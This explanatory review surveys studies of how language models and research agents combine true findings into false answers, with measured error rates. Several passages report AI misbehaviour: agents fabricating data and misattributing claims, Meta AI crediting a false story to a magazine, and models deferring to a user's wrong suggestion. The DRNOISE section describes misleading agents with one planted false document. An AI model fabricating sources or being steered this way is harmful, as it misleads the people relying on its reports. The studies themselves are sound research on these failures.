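- **Request stated as fact:** the user asked for a waterproof jacket, for example, and the answer calls the chosen jacket waterproof although its record doesn't say so.
- **Contradiction:** the claim conflicts with the item's record and fits neither of the other descriptions.

Only errors of the "wrong item" type match what happened to Dick Hanley. The researchers tested four open models in four settings and found errors in all 16 combinations, at very different rates. In customer service for a telecom company, Qwen3-32B made such errors in 54.1% of runs, Llama 3.3 70B in 27.4%, and Gemma 4 31B in only 0.6%. All of the Qwen and Llama errors credited the chosen item with another item's facts. So some fairly recent models still merge records often.

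Overall error rates are a poor guide to how often models combine true findings into a false statement. Mixtral 8x7B, an older model, made errors in 34.0% of airline runs, but nearly all of those errors were contradictions. In online shopping, between 63.3% and 96.4% of each model's errors were requests stated as facts. The shopping sample was also deliberately rich in errors, so its overall rates don't show how common errors normally are.

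Models sometimes made these errors even when they completed the task correctly. Of the airline runs in which Mixtral completed the task correctly, 32.0% still contained one of these errors. For Qwen in telecom, the figure was 17.1%, but this is only about 7 of 41 runs because Qwen completed so few of those tasks.

Zhu, Guo and Dong also tried to correct the errors. Their method checks a suspicious claim against the chosen item's own record. If the record contains the value, the method substitutes it; otherwise, it may delete the claim. In shopping, this cut the share of affected runs from 51.4% to 6.2%, and the corrected answers contained about 81% as many claims as the originals. The true share may be higher than 6.2% because the researchers mostly used their own detection method to judge the corrected answers.

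A model can also confuse one person or record with another before it writes anything. In *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, Babu and Indukuri (2026) gave agents 60 tasks, such as emailing "Alex" when the name could refer to several people. The agents always chose the right tool, but with methods that acted directly, they picked the wrong person, document or account in 24.0% to 26.0% of runs. Methods that first had to identify the target made no such errors in this test, though they completed fewer tasks because they more often stopped to ask. The tasks were designed to be confusing, so error rates in ordinary use are probably lower. A search that returned the wrong Alex's record would distort a combined answer in the same way as Gurram's altered inputs.

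A name alone can't show whether two records concern the same person. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) tested five models on historical people from the Mongol world. Given only the names, none of the models correctly separated any of five pairs of different people with identical names. When also given evidence from the sources, such as dates and family ties, the models were about 88% to 100% accurate on a broader set of names that crossed languages. Models can therefore use such evidence well when asked whether two records match. But users don't ask for this check when they request a biography or the revenue of a company whose subsidiary shares its name.

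### Events in the wrong order and invented causes

The order in which a text presents events can also mislead. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) give an example in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*. In the true story, Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and Amy later goes out with John. In the false version, the outing comes first, so Mike's violence seems to be a reaction to it. All the events happened, but the changed order makes Amy seem partly to blame.

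The researchers used this idea to build a test called MontageLie. They took 1,303 summaries of television episodes and books, and had GPT-4o mini split each one into events in chronological order. A program shuffled the events. The model then wrote a new narrative one event at a time, under instructions to present each event as happening after the text so far. The researchers controlled how much the order changed:

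disorder = pairs of events in reversed order / [n(n − 1) / 2]

Here n is the number of events, and the denominator is the number of possible pairs of events. Amy's story has three events, which make three pairs. Moving the outing from last place to first reverses two of those pairs, giving a disorder of 0.67. Each summary has four false versions, ranging from a disorder of 0.80–0.90, which should be easiest to detect, to 0.05–0.15, which should be hardest. People who checked 200 false versions found that, at each level of disorder, at least 96% had changed the meaning and at least 98% had kept the events themselves intact.

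Zheng and colleagues then tested whether automatic checkers could tell the correct summaries from the false ones. The scores below are the percentage chance that a checker rates a randomly chosen correct summary above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 50.

| Checker | What it examines | Average | Easiest | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, using GPT-4o mini | Each claim separately | 50.45 | 50.85 | 49.65 |
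| AlignScore | Each sentence separately | 56.63 | 56.51 | 56.30 |
| GPT-4o mini | The whole text | 64.23 | 68.77 | 58.57 |
| DoveScore, using GPT-4o mini | Each claim, and the order of events | 65.25 | 69.06 | 57.87 |

FActScore did no better than guessing, as expected, because it checks each claim separately and each event is true on its own. The same model did almost 14 points better when it read the whole text. DoveScore, the researchers' own method, also checks claims separately but lowers the score for events whose order differs from the source. It did much better than FActScore, but only about one point better than the model reading the whole text.

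All these checkers performed poorly, but they used fairly small models from 2025 or earlier, and stronger current models may do much better. MontageLie doesn't show how often models scramble events by accident, because the researchers created the false versions on purpose.

Joining two true findings with an invented cause is a similar error. Chiang and Lee give the deliberately silly example that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. The error would be harder to spot if the connection were plausible. Suppose a news search finds that Tarnbeck opened a factory in January 2025, and the corrected calculation shows that revenue grew 11.1% that year. These findings don't show that the factory raised revenue by 11.1%.

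If the answer states the cause outright, a checker can treat it as another claim and look for support. Checking is harder when the answer only says that Tarnbeck opened a factory and revenue then grew 11.1%, because many readers will infer a cause that the sentence never states.

Sometimes a sentence's grammar leaves it unclear how the facts in it are connected. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) discusses a summary that placed remarks by Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, "after US President Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". The source supports this if it means that Merkel spoke after Brexit and after Trump's comments on climate change, but not if it means that Trump had commented on both. Two careful checkers could therefore disagree about whether the source supports the sentence.

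### Findings restated without their limits

A finding usually holds for a particular group of people, period and comparison. A summary that leaves out these limits can turn a true finding into a much broader claim.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, describe a trial of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, in young people with type 2 diabetes. The original text concluded that, at either of two weekly doses, the drug controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks, and that it did not affect body mass index. Llama 3.3 70B's summary called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood sugar control in this group. It omitted the doses, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo, and made a broad claim about safety.

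Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They counted a conclusion as broad if it did any of three things:

- It described a result as if it applied to a whole category, without a quantity or a reference to the people studied.
- It reported the result in the present tense.
- It recommended an action.

The table gives the percentage of AI summaries of 100 medical abstracts that had a broad conclusion. The models were tested in March 2025. Twenty percent of the original abstracts had a broad conclusion. The accuracy prompt told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

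| Model | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

The study's headline finding is that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. These figures are the results minus the original 20%, and they include results for a third prompt that asked the model to work step by step. Asking for accuracy made the problem worse in every model that Peters and Chin-Yee tested this way except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may make inaccuracies more likely, but they did not test this. Reducing the randomness of the model's output to a minimum cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

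Human summarisers did better than the models. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarise 100 full medical articles that experts had summarised for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). These experts were writing for other experts, so the models might have fared better against press offices or newspapers.

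The percentages measure how often the models went beyond the text they were summarising, not how often they made false statements. Changing "did not result in" to "does not increase" counts as overgeneralising, though many readers would hardly notice the difference. Peters and Chin-Yee also did not assess whether other evidence justified the broader conclusions.

Even light editing may change a text's meaning. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI tools changed the meaning of texts when asked only to correct their grammar.

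Losing these limits can cause a further error when an answer combines findings, because the limits often show that two findings are about different things. Suppose one trial tests a drug in teenagers for 26 weeks and another tests it in adults for two years. If the model reduces both results to "the drug works", the answer may present them as two confirmations of one claim. *TriQua* (2026) describes how a checker can lose the same details if it splits the answer into very small facts.

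### Failures to integrate evidence in research reports

Deep research agents combine findings on a much larger scale. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) lists reconciling sources among these agents' main challenges, along with organising the report and keeping it logically consistent. *DeepFact* (2026) has one category for reports that blend results from different studies into one narrative and another for reports that use evidence from a different setting. It is hard to measure how often true findings combine into a false statement because a report can also be wrong for many other reasons.

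Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, compared agents' conclusions with those of Cochrane reviews, in which experts gather and weigh the studies on a medical question. The agents could search the web, but the software blocked the reviews themselves so that the agents could not simply copy the answer. Precision was the share of an agent's facts that the review supported, reduced further for contradictions:

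precision = share supported × (1 − share contradicted)

If the review supported six of ten facts and contradicted one, precision would be 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Recall was the share of facts in the experts' conclusion that the agent's answer covered. The best of eight systems, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, scored only 0.337 on F1, where 1 is perfect. Consumer services such as Google's AI Overviews scored between 0.361 and 0.522, even though they had access to the reviews.

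These scores suggest that the agents were poor at reaching the experts' conclusions, but they don't measure only mistakes in combining evidence. An agent could also lose points by failing to find a study, leaving something out, or stating a true fact that the review did not mention. The precision labels were uncertain too, since two medical experts agreed with each other on only 69% of them.

The OPPO team tried to separate the causes of failure by sorting the failures in about 1,000 reports by deep research agents into 14 categories. The percentages below are shares of all the failures found, so they don't show how many reports had each problem.

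| Stage | Failure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Misunderstanding the request | 10.55% |
| Reasoning | Shallow analysis | 11.09% |
| Reasoning | Covering only part of the problem | 0.90% |
| Reasoning | Sticking to a plan that no longer works | 5.60% |
| Retrieval | Gathering too little outside information | 16.30% |
| Retrieval | Failing to extract or use important information | 2.26% |
| Retrieval | Failing to integrate information consistently | 2.91% |
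| Retrieval | Presenting information without regard to its reliability or the user's needs | 2.91% |
| Retrieval | Failing to verify sources or cross-check data | 8.72% |
| Generation | Repeating material as padding | 2.51% |
| Generation | Poor organisation | 2.26% |
| Generation | Departing from the required style or format | 10.73% |
| Generation | Lack of rigour, such as hiding uncertainty | 4.31% |
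| Generation | Inventing plausible methods, data or cases | 18.95% |

Integration failure, at 2.91%, seems to be a minor problem, while invention is the largest. This seems to conflict with the OPPO team's conclusion that agents struggle to integrate evidence. That conclusion makes more sense if "integration" covers most of the retrieval stage, which accounts for 33.10% of failures.

The narrow category doesn't capture every bad combination either. The team's example of an integration failure is a report that promised more than 25 tablets but listed specifications for only 14. Anyone can find that mistake by reading the report closely. The error with the high-speed trains was a clearer case of combining evidence that didn't belong together, but the team classified it as a failure to extract or use important information. Finding it required opening the 2017 source and noticing which trains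 it was about.

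## When sources disagree, copy one another or are unreliable

Suppose the financial database gives Aldermoor's 2025 revenue as $400 million and a news article gives $430 million. Both figures may be correct if they use different currencies or refer to two companies with the same name. If they do conflict, at least one source is wrong. Unless the developer has added a step for comparing sources, the model produces one figure as it writes the sentence. Both are in its context, and each makes its own digits more likely to come next.

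### One false page among true records

*DRNOISE* (2026) tested what deep research agents do when one false document contradicts the true ones. Each of its 100 tasks has one correct answer. No record states that answer directly, but an agent can work it out from either of two sets of records. One task asks which supplier held a current safety certificate on March 31, 2024, and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. The correct answer, based on the certificates and delivery logs, is Brindle Components. The researchers then added a short trade-press review that named Orison Fabrication instead, and left everything else unchanged.

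| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it | Correct answers that changed to the false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |

The researchers examined one set of GPT-5.4's runs in detail. With the false document present, the agent still found at least one true record in every task. But it searched an average of 4.5 times, compared with 7.1 without the document, and found a complete set of records in 16 tasks instead of 45. The agent apparently tended to stop searching once it had something that looked like an answer.

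A small tendency to stop can do a lot of damage. In a simplified version of the researchers' model, disproving the false answer takes m further steps, and the agent gives up before each one with probability s. Even if it always answers correctly once it has the disproof, it gives the false answer with probability:

1 − (1 − s)^m

If s is 0.3 and m is 4, that is 76%.

GPT-5.4 did far better when it didn't have to search. When it was given all the records at once, it answered all 100 tasks correctly, and 91 of 100 when the records included the false document. So once it had the evidence, it could usually weigh it correctly. But in two runs that the researchers read closely, the agent gave the false answer after its searches had already returned evidence that disproved it.

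A general instruction to verify the evidence raised the number of correct answers from 12 to 28. An instruction that distinguished summaries from underlying records raised it to 67, but whoever writes such an instruction has to know what form the misleading evidence will take. Even when presented as an anonymous forum post, the false claim displaced 54.3% of previously correct answers, compared with 82.7% as an official audit report and 84.0% as a trade review.

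The test is deliberately harsh because the falsehood is stated plainly, while the truth has to be pieced together from scattered information. When the researchers replaced one set of records with a report that stated the true answer directly, GPT-5.4 got 63 tasks right instead of 12. The largest drops therefore apply to questions whose answers take work to assemble, but people tend to give research agents just such questions.

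People seem to cope with false search results much better than GPT-5 does. In *The Synthetic Web* (2026), one false article at the top of the results cut GPT-5's accuracy from 65.1% to 18.2%, while the accuracy of people using the same search tool fell from 98% to 93%.

### When a tool contradicts what the model learned

A tool output can also conflict with what the model learned in training. *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) lists outdated tool data, false tool data and misuse of the tool among the causes. Researchers have to know which source is right before they can tell whether the model relied on it.

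Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026), in *MemToC*, arranged this with 542 factual questions. Each model first answered from memory. It then got the same question with a tool output that the researchers had made correct or incorrect. The four models trained to follow instructions, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters, mostly went with the tool:

- When memory was right and the tool wrong, they kept the right answer in 6.5% to 17.1% of cases.
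- When memory was wrong and the tool right, they followed the tool in 86.0% to 93.1%.
- When both were wrong, they repeated the tool's answer in 78.4% to 86.0%.

Following the tool is a reasonable habit if tools are usually right, and a small model's memory is often wrong. The habit does harm when a tool returns something the model could have recognised as false. Training can help a model keep its correct answers in such cases, but it sometimes makes the model much less likely to follow correct tools. After one kind of training, Llama 3.1 8B kept 31.6% of its correct answers, up from 17.1%, and followed correct tools almost as often as before. The same training raised the share of correct answers Mistral 7B kept from 10.9% to 53.4%, but the model then followed correct tools only 57.9% of the time, down from 86.0%. It also became much more likely to answer after a tool error.

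These models are small, and larger ones may choose better. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models more readily adopted a source's error when it matched a wrong answer they already found plausible. Tests that replace a correct result with an arbitrary wrong value can miss this effect.

### How the finished answer hides the conflict

The model may give whichever figure it picks for Aldermoor without mentioning that there was another. Varlamov and colleagues asked two people to choose the best response in each of 100 conflicts, and the two generally preferred one that stated the disagreement.

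Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, measured how much disagreement lies behind written answers. They gave three models 100 contentious questions, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design, with web pages on both sides. They then split each answer into claims and compared every claim with every page separately:

conflict share = claims with at least one supporting and one contradicting page / all claims

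A claim that acknowledges both sides counts as supported by both, so careful wording lowers the share. The share was 51% for GPT-5.4 Mini, 53% for GPT-5.4 Nano and 54% for Qwen3-32B. Prompting the models for balance hardly helped. The lowest share was 50%, and one such prompt raised Qwen's to 56%.

FActScore and similar measures miss this because they count a claim as supported if any page supports it. Liu and colleagues describe an answer with six claims, each of which has a supporting page. The answer scores 100% on FActScore, but four of the claims also have a contradicting page, so its conflict share is 67%. The newer measure, conflict share, assesses claims one at a time, so an answer that gives one side in one sentence and the other side in the next could still get a high conflict share even though it presents both sides.

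Models can also be too reluctant to commit to a conclusion. *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (2026) used medical questions on which studies disagree, and required answers to give a main conclusion and keep the opposing findings as limitations. An automated analysis attributed 69.16% of the failures to answers that did not commit to a main conclusion. An instruction to be balanced could therefore make some answers worse. If nine good studies support a conclusion and one weak study opposes it, the reader needs to know how the evidence is weighted as well as that the studies disagree.

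### Three sources, or one source three times

Agreement between sources can mislead as well. Take a claim that is equally likely to be true or false, and sources that are right 80% of the time. A source confirms the claim with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false, so one confirmation multiplies the odds by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. If three sources reach the same answer independently, the odds are:

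4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1

Now suppose that the second and third sources copied the first. They would agree with it whether it was right or wrong, so their agreement adds nothing:

4 × 1 × 1 = 4 to 1

The claim is 98.5% likely to be true if the three sources are independent, but only 80% likely if they all trace back to one source. A system that counts links can't distinguish these cases, so it gives the copied claim a one in 65 chance of being false when the real chance is one in five. The error grows with the number of copies. With ten, the system calculates odds of over a million to one that the claim is true, while the correct odds are still 4 to 1.

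Many real cases fall in between. Three newspapers might start from one agency report and each add checks or mistakes of their own. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, model this with a shared source that may be wrong and three reports that may each garble it. Dependence is the correlation between one report being correct and another being correct. They used reports that are right 65% of the time. With 80%, the same model gives these results when all three reports agree:

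| Dependence | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent errors) | 64 to 1 | 98.5% |
| 0.3 | 9.1 to 1 | 90.1% |
| 0.6 | 5.6 to 1 | 84.8% |
| 1 (exact copies) | 4 to 1 | 80.0% |

Even a modest dependence of 0.3 removes most of the apparent strength of three agreeing reports.

Copying is common in news. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) compared 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because many articles' near-copies were not among the 200,000. Most of the genuine matches in a labelled sample came from news agencies, shared owners or syndication.

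The researchers also tested whether models count copies as confirmations. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people, so the models could judge them only from the reports, and asked whether each claim was true. The table shows the share of claims each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three differently worded reports | Three copies and a note that they are one source |
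|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

Copies strongly affected the two small models. The increases in acceptance were not statistically significant for the Gemini models, and Flash already accepted nearly every claim after one report. The number of outlets seemed to matter most for Llama, which accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from a single outlet. The note about the shared source made no significant difference to the small models. Gemini 2.5 Pro overreacted to the note. It accepted 64% of claims with one report but none with three labelled copies, although three copies provide as much evidence as one report. It also rejected every true claim about invented people that carried the note.

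Newer models can account for the dependence between reports when they are told how large it is. Shao and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol six reports from two sources, along with the exact degree of dependence, and then told them to count each source only once. Where the reports' errors were independent, both models followed this instruction in all 744 cases, and their answers got worse. The mean squared distance from the correct probability rose by 0.044, almost exactly the error built into the rule, so their original answers had been close to perfect. The instruction made the answers of the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 worse when errors were independent and better when the reports were exact copies. But the degree of dependence between web pages is seldom stated, so models usually lack the figure they need for this calculation.

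Software can instead remove copies before the model reads them. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into 15,084 real articles and showed the model only the earliest article in each group of copies. This cut the share of false claims that phi4 accepted from between 57% and 67% to 9% when the copies were verbatim, 14% when a language model had reworded them and 34% when the rewording added invented details. The share of true claims it accepted also fell, by 2.4 percentage points.

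Copies are hard to find. Comparing wording linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to the original but none of the articles that language models had reworded. Comparing the names and figures in the articles caught 91% of the rewrites by the language model phi4. However, it recognised only 17% of the cases in which two outlets had drawn on the same source, such as an agency story or press release, because journalists usually add their own details.

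The same problem arises in a system with several agents. Three subagents that read the same page and report the same thing to a lead agent count as one source. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents drew on a shared feed, and more than half of the rumours passed both a majority vote and a review by a judge model, even though the judge could see the original material.

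### Pages written by AI

Language models have made it easy to produce many differently worded pages from one source, and AI search systems now cite such pages. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four systems. Of the 19,154 cited pages whose text they could extract, the detection program Pangram classified about 16% as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

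These figures are probably too low. Pangram flagged none of 200 human-written texts as AI-written, but it missed 31.4% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as AI-written. The figures also don't measure falsehood, since an AI-written page can be accurate. Agreement between AI-written pages can be weak corroboration, because pages from the same model, or from models with similar training, may repeat the same mistake without any copying that a text comparison could find.

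There is some evidence that AI systems prefer to cite AI-written pages, which would add to the problem. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites an audit by Kakimov and colleagues in which Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, cited AI-generated documents more often than human ones, even after allowing for search rank. In the simulations in *RAG Collapse* (2026), models disproportionately cited pages they had written themselves, and their answers to questions of opinion grew more alike.

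### Two tests of false stories in circulation

In August 2026, two organisations published tests of how AI systems handle false claims already in circulation, and the results look contradictory. The first, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), was a joint experiment with NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods. It used 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them. For each story, the researchers wrote a neutral question and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. They put the 30 questions to four search engines and six chatbots with web access.

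An AI answer counted as a debunk only if it challenged the story at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. Chatbots did this about three-quarters of the time. To compare them with search engines, NPR counted only complete failures to challenge a story. A search engine failed only if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. Chatbots still failed less often, even though this standard was lenient towards search engines.

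AI summaries above the search results failed more often than the links did. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, Bing's failed on most of those for which they appeared, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many "failed" answers still gave useful context. One of Meta AI's answers shows why NPR was strict about such answers. Asked about a claim that Ukrainian soldiers were staying illegally in France, Meta AI attributed it to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. It added only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

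The second test came from Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, which recorded 39 major errors by ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models over five months. Its reporters asked about each claim just before publishing a fact check, and again afterwards. This timing is probably an important reason why the chatbots look worse here than in NPR's test. All of NPR's stories had fact checks from NewsGuard, and some had been circulating for months, whereas Full Fact first asked when a reliable account was least likely to exist. After publication, several models corrected themselves by citing the new article, although others repeated their mistakes. A working paper that NPR describes similarly found that AI tools were wrong more often when doubtful sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that NewsGuard had found a year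 earlier that web search made chatbots more prone to repeat falsehoods during breaking news.

The material differed too. NPR asked about events, which a model can look up in text, whereas 32 of Full Fact's 39 errors concerned a picture or video. Examples include a fake photograph of a broken Ryanair window and a fire in Glasgow that Grok placed in Tel Aviv. OpenAI pointed out that the questions linked to social media posts instead of supplying the image files. A model that couldn't open the picture could only guess or rely on what others had written about it.

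The totals also can't be used to compare error rates, because Full Fact reported 39 errors without saying how many questions it asked. Full Fact also reached the models through developer interfaces, whereas NewsGuard used the chatbots by hand. Google complained that Full Fact had tested outdated models, and said that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when Google retried them, but by then Full Fact's articles were online, where Gemini could find them.

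## How an early error spreads through a long task

If an agent accepts a false claim on a page, or misreads a true one, the mistake becomes part of the text that the model reads before every later step. The model can then base its next search query on the mistake and get back pages that seem to confirm it.

### From a wrong finding to the next search

*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to identify a snooker match from a list of clues. One clue was that the losing player had turned professional after 2010 and before 2017. Early on, the agent proposed the final of the 2021 UK Championship, in which Zhao Xintong beat Luca Brecel, without checking it against most of the clues. It then called the match a strong candidate and searched for the year Zhao turned professional. The answer, 2016, seemed to fit, but the clue was about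 the loser and Zhao had won. Next, the agent looked into the referee's career and found no date that matched the relevant clue, but it still gave the same match as its final answer.

These later searches were very unlikely to expose the mistake, because a search for Zhao's career returns pages about Zhao. The agent would have had to drop the name and go back to the clues to find the right match.

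Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, measured how a wrong idea affects each stage of a search. Ten models answered questions by searching small collections of fictional documents. In some runs, the user suggested a wrong answer, said they were unsure and asked the model to check it. The suggestion had no detectable effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5, but other models lost a lot of accuracy at different stages:

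- With GPT-5.6 Luna, accuracy fell by 43.5 percentage points. The model's searches turned up a document supporting the right answer in 55.5 points fewer runs.
- With Qwen3-Next, accuracy fell by 34.0 points. The right documents usually still appeared in the results, but the model opened one in 32.5 points fewer runs.
- With MiniMax M2.5, accuracy fell by 21.5 points. Even when the model had opened a document supporting the right answer, 45% of its replies were wrong and named the suggested person.

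Luna often repeated the suggested name in its queries, and the search tool ranked documents by matching words. Such a tool can return results that appear to support a guess even if the model doesn't favor it. But the effects were smaller and less consistent when the model produced the first idea itself, so deference to the user may explain part of the loss.

An agent's earlier work can also keep it on the wrong path. Xiao and Yu gave models a record of ten earlier search steps that either followed a dead end or looked at irrelevant documents. Qwen3-Next moved to a productive line of search in 87% of runs after the irrelevant steps, but in only 23.5% after the dead end. Seven other models showed the same effect, with drops of 3.6 to 17.4 points.

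*Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of runs by a public research agent. Both runs in a pair began with the same query and the same collection of documents, but the search tool listed documents supporting a claim first in one run and documents opposing it first in the other. By the fourth search, the queries differed in 63.9% of pairs, though some may have differed only in wording. In 49% of runs, the evidence in the first two documents the agent read had a different overall stance (supporting, opposing or neutral) from the whole collection.

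### How errors add up

Suppose that a report contains n claims, and that each is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of at least one error is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a report makes 100 claims and each is 97% reliable, the chance that it contains at least one error is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95%.

The result changes if claims depend on one another. Suppose that the claims come in groups, and that each group rests on one finding and is either entirely right or entirely wrong. Each claim still has a 3% chance of being wrong, so the average is three errors per report in every row of this table:

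| What the 100 claims rest on | Reports with at least one error | Average number of errors in those reports |
|---|---|---|
| 100 separate findings | 95.2% | 3.1 |
| 10 findings, with 10 claims each | 26.3% | 11.4 |
| 1 finding | 3.0% | 100 |

Fewer reports contain errors, but the ones with errors have many. All three rows are compatible with an accuracy of 97% per claim, so a reader can't tell from that figure which kind of report to expect.

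The table holds the average error rate fixed. If an early error instead causes mistakes in later claims that would otherwise have been right, the same number of reports contain an error, but those reports contain more errors.

An early error is easier to find by spot-checking when it has spread to more claims. If 3 of 100 claims are wrong, checking five at random against outside sources has a 14% chance of finding an error. If 10 are wrong, the chance is 42%. Comparing the claims with each other may find nothing, because claims that share a mistake can agree.

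*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that was comparing weather forecasts. When it averaged the forecast error over a grid, it divided by the 121 latitudes instead of the 240 longitudes. This made every error figure about 1.41 times its correct value (√(240/121)). Because all the figures grew by the same factor, the ratios between them stayed correct, as did the conclusion about which forecast was better. The agent reviewed its own work but did not notice that the main figures were wrong.

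### An audit of six research agents

Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, looked for errors throughout the research process as well as in the final report. Their test, DeepHalluBench, sorts what they call hallucinations into four types:

- Grounding hallucinations are fabricated or misattributed claims.
- Noise-induced hallucinations occur when the agent retrieves relevant evidence but neglects it.
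- Intent hallucinations occur when the agent's plan departs from the request or ignores one of its conditions.
- Propagation hallucinations are actions that build on an earlier hallucination.

To find errors, a language model splits the request into separate conditions, the agent's plans into single actions, and the agent's interim summaries and final report into single claims. Software then looks for the five passages most relevant to each claim. For a claim in the final report, it searches the cited pages. For an interim claim, it searches everything the agent has retrieved. A small classifier settles the clear cases, and a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, judges the rest. If a cited claim fails, the system checks it against all the retrieved pages and counts it as misattributed if one of them supports it, or as fabricated if none does. An interim claim can also pass if it follows reasonably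 from earlier supported claims.

For each action, the language model receives the request, the previous actions and related findings, and checks whether the action departs from the request or relies on a hallucinated finding. A further step identifies any conditions in the request that no action addressed.

Neglected evidence has a more complicated score. The system groups similar passages, ranks the groups by relevance, and gives each ignored group a penalty:

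penalty = passages in the group × lower-ranked groups that the agent used / rank of the group

If the agent ignores three passages in the second-ranked group but uses five lower-ranked groups, the penalty is 3 × 5 / 2 = 7.5. The final score is the total penalty divided by an estimate of the worst possible total. An agent that ignores important studies can get a high score even if every claim in its report is correct and well supported, so this use of "hallucination" is broader than the usual one.

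The 100 queries were deliberately difficult. Zhan and colleagues started with 322 candidates from three existing tests and kept the 75 on which two other agents had the worst hallucination scores. They made the other 25 by changing details in answerable questions until no answer existed. The table shows percentages, except for neglected evidence, where the worst score is 1.

| Agent | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Neglected evidence | Actions that depart from the request | Neglected conditions | Actions built on a hallucination |
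|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0.28 | 0.4% | 18.8% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 0.31 | 3.9% | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 0.39 | 3.1% | 18.4% | 0.2% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 0.24 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | 0.48 | – | – | – |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 0.10 | 2.2% | 28.5% | 0.9% |

Fabrication affected about 10% to 15% of claims and misattribution about 7% to 21%. No agent was best on every measure. Salesforce's open-source agent neglected the least evidence but had the most misattributions and neglected the most conditions. Grok's website did not show the agent's plans, so the researchers could not assess its actions.

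These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use because of how the researchers chose the queries. They also reconstructed each run from what the product displayed, so a claim could count as fabricated if its source was a page the product did not show. On the other hand, they instructed the judging model to accept doubtful claims. The claim checker's labels matched human labels for 95.2% of claims in one standard test and 87.3% in another, so differences of a few points between agents may mean little.

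### Is propagation a systemic cause of failure?

Zhan and colleagues conclude that the failures come from systemic mechanisms, "especially hallucination propagation". But in the five agents they could assess, only 0.2% to 1.8% of actions built directly on a hallucination, which they describe as relatively rare.

The low figure is compatible with their conclusion. It covers only actions, so it leaves out false claims that lead to other false claims. Research runs also contain many actions, about 155 on average in 20 runs that people checked by hand. At that length, the measured rates would mean between 0.3 and 2.8 such actions per run, and one can be enough to lead an agent to research the wrong snooker match.

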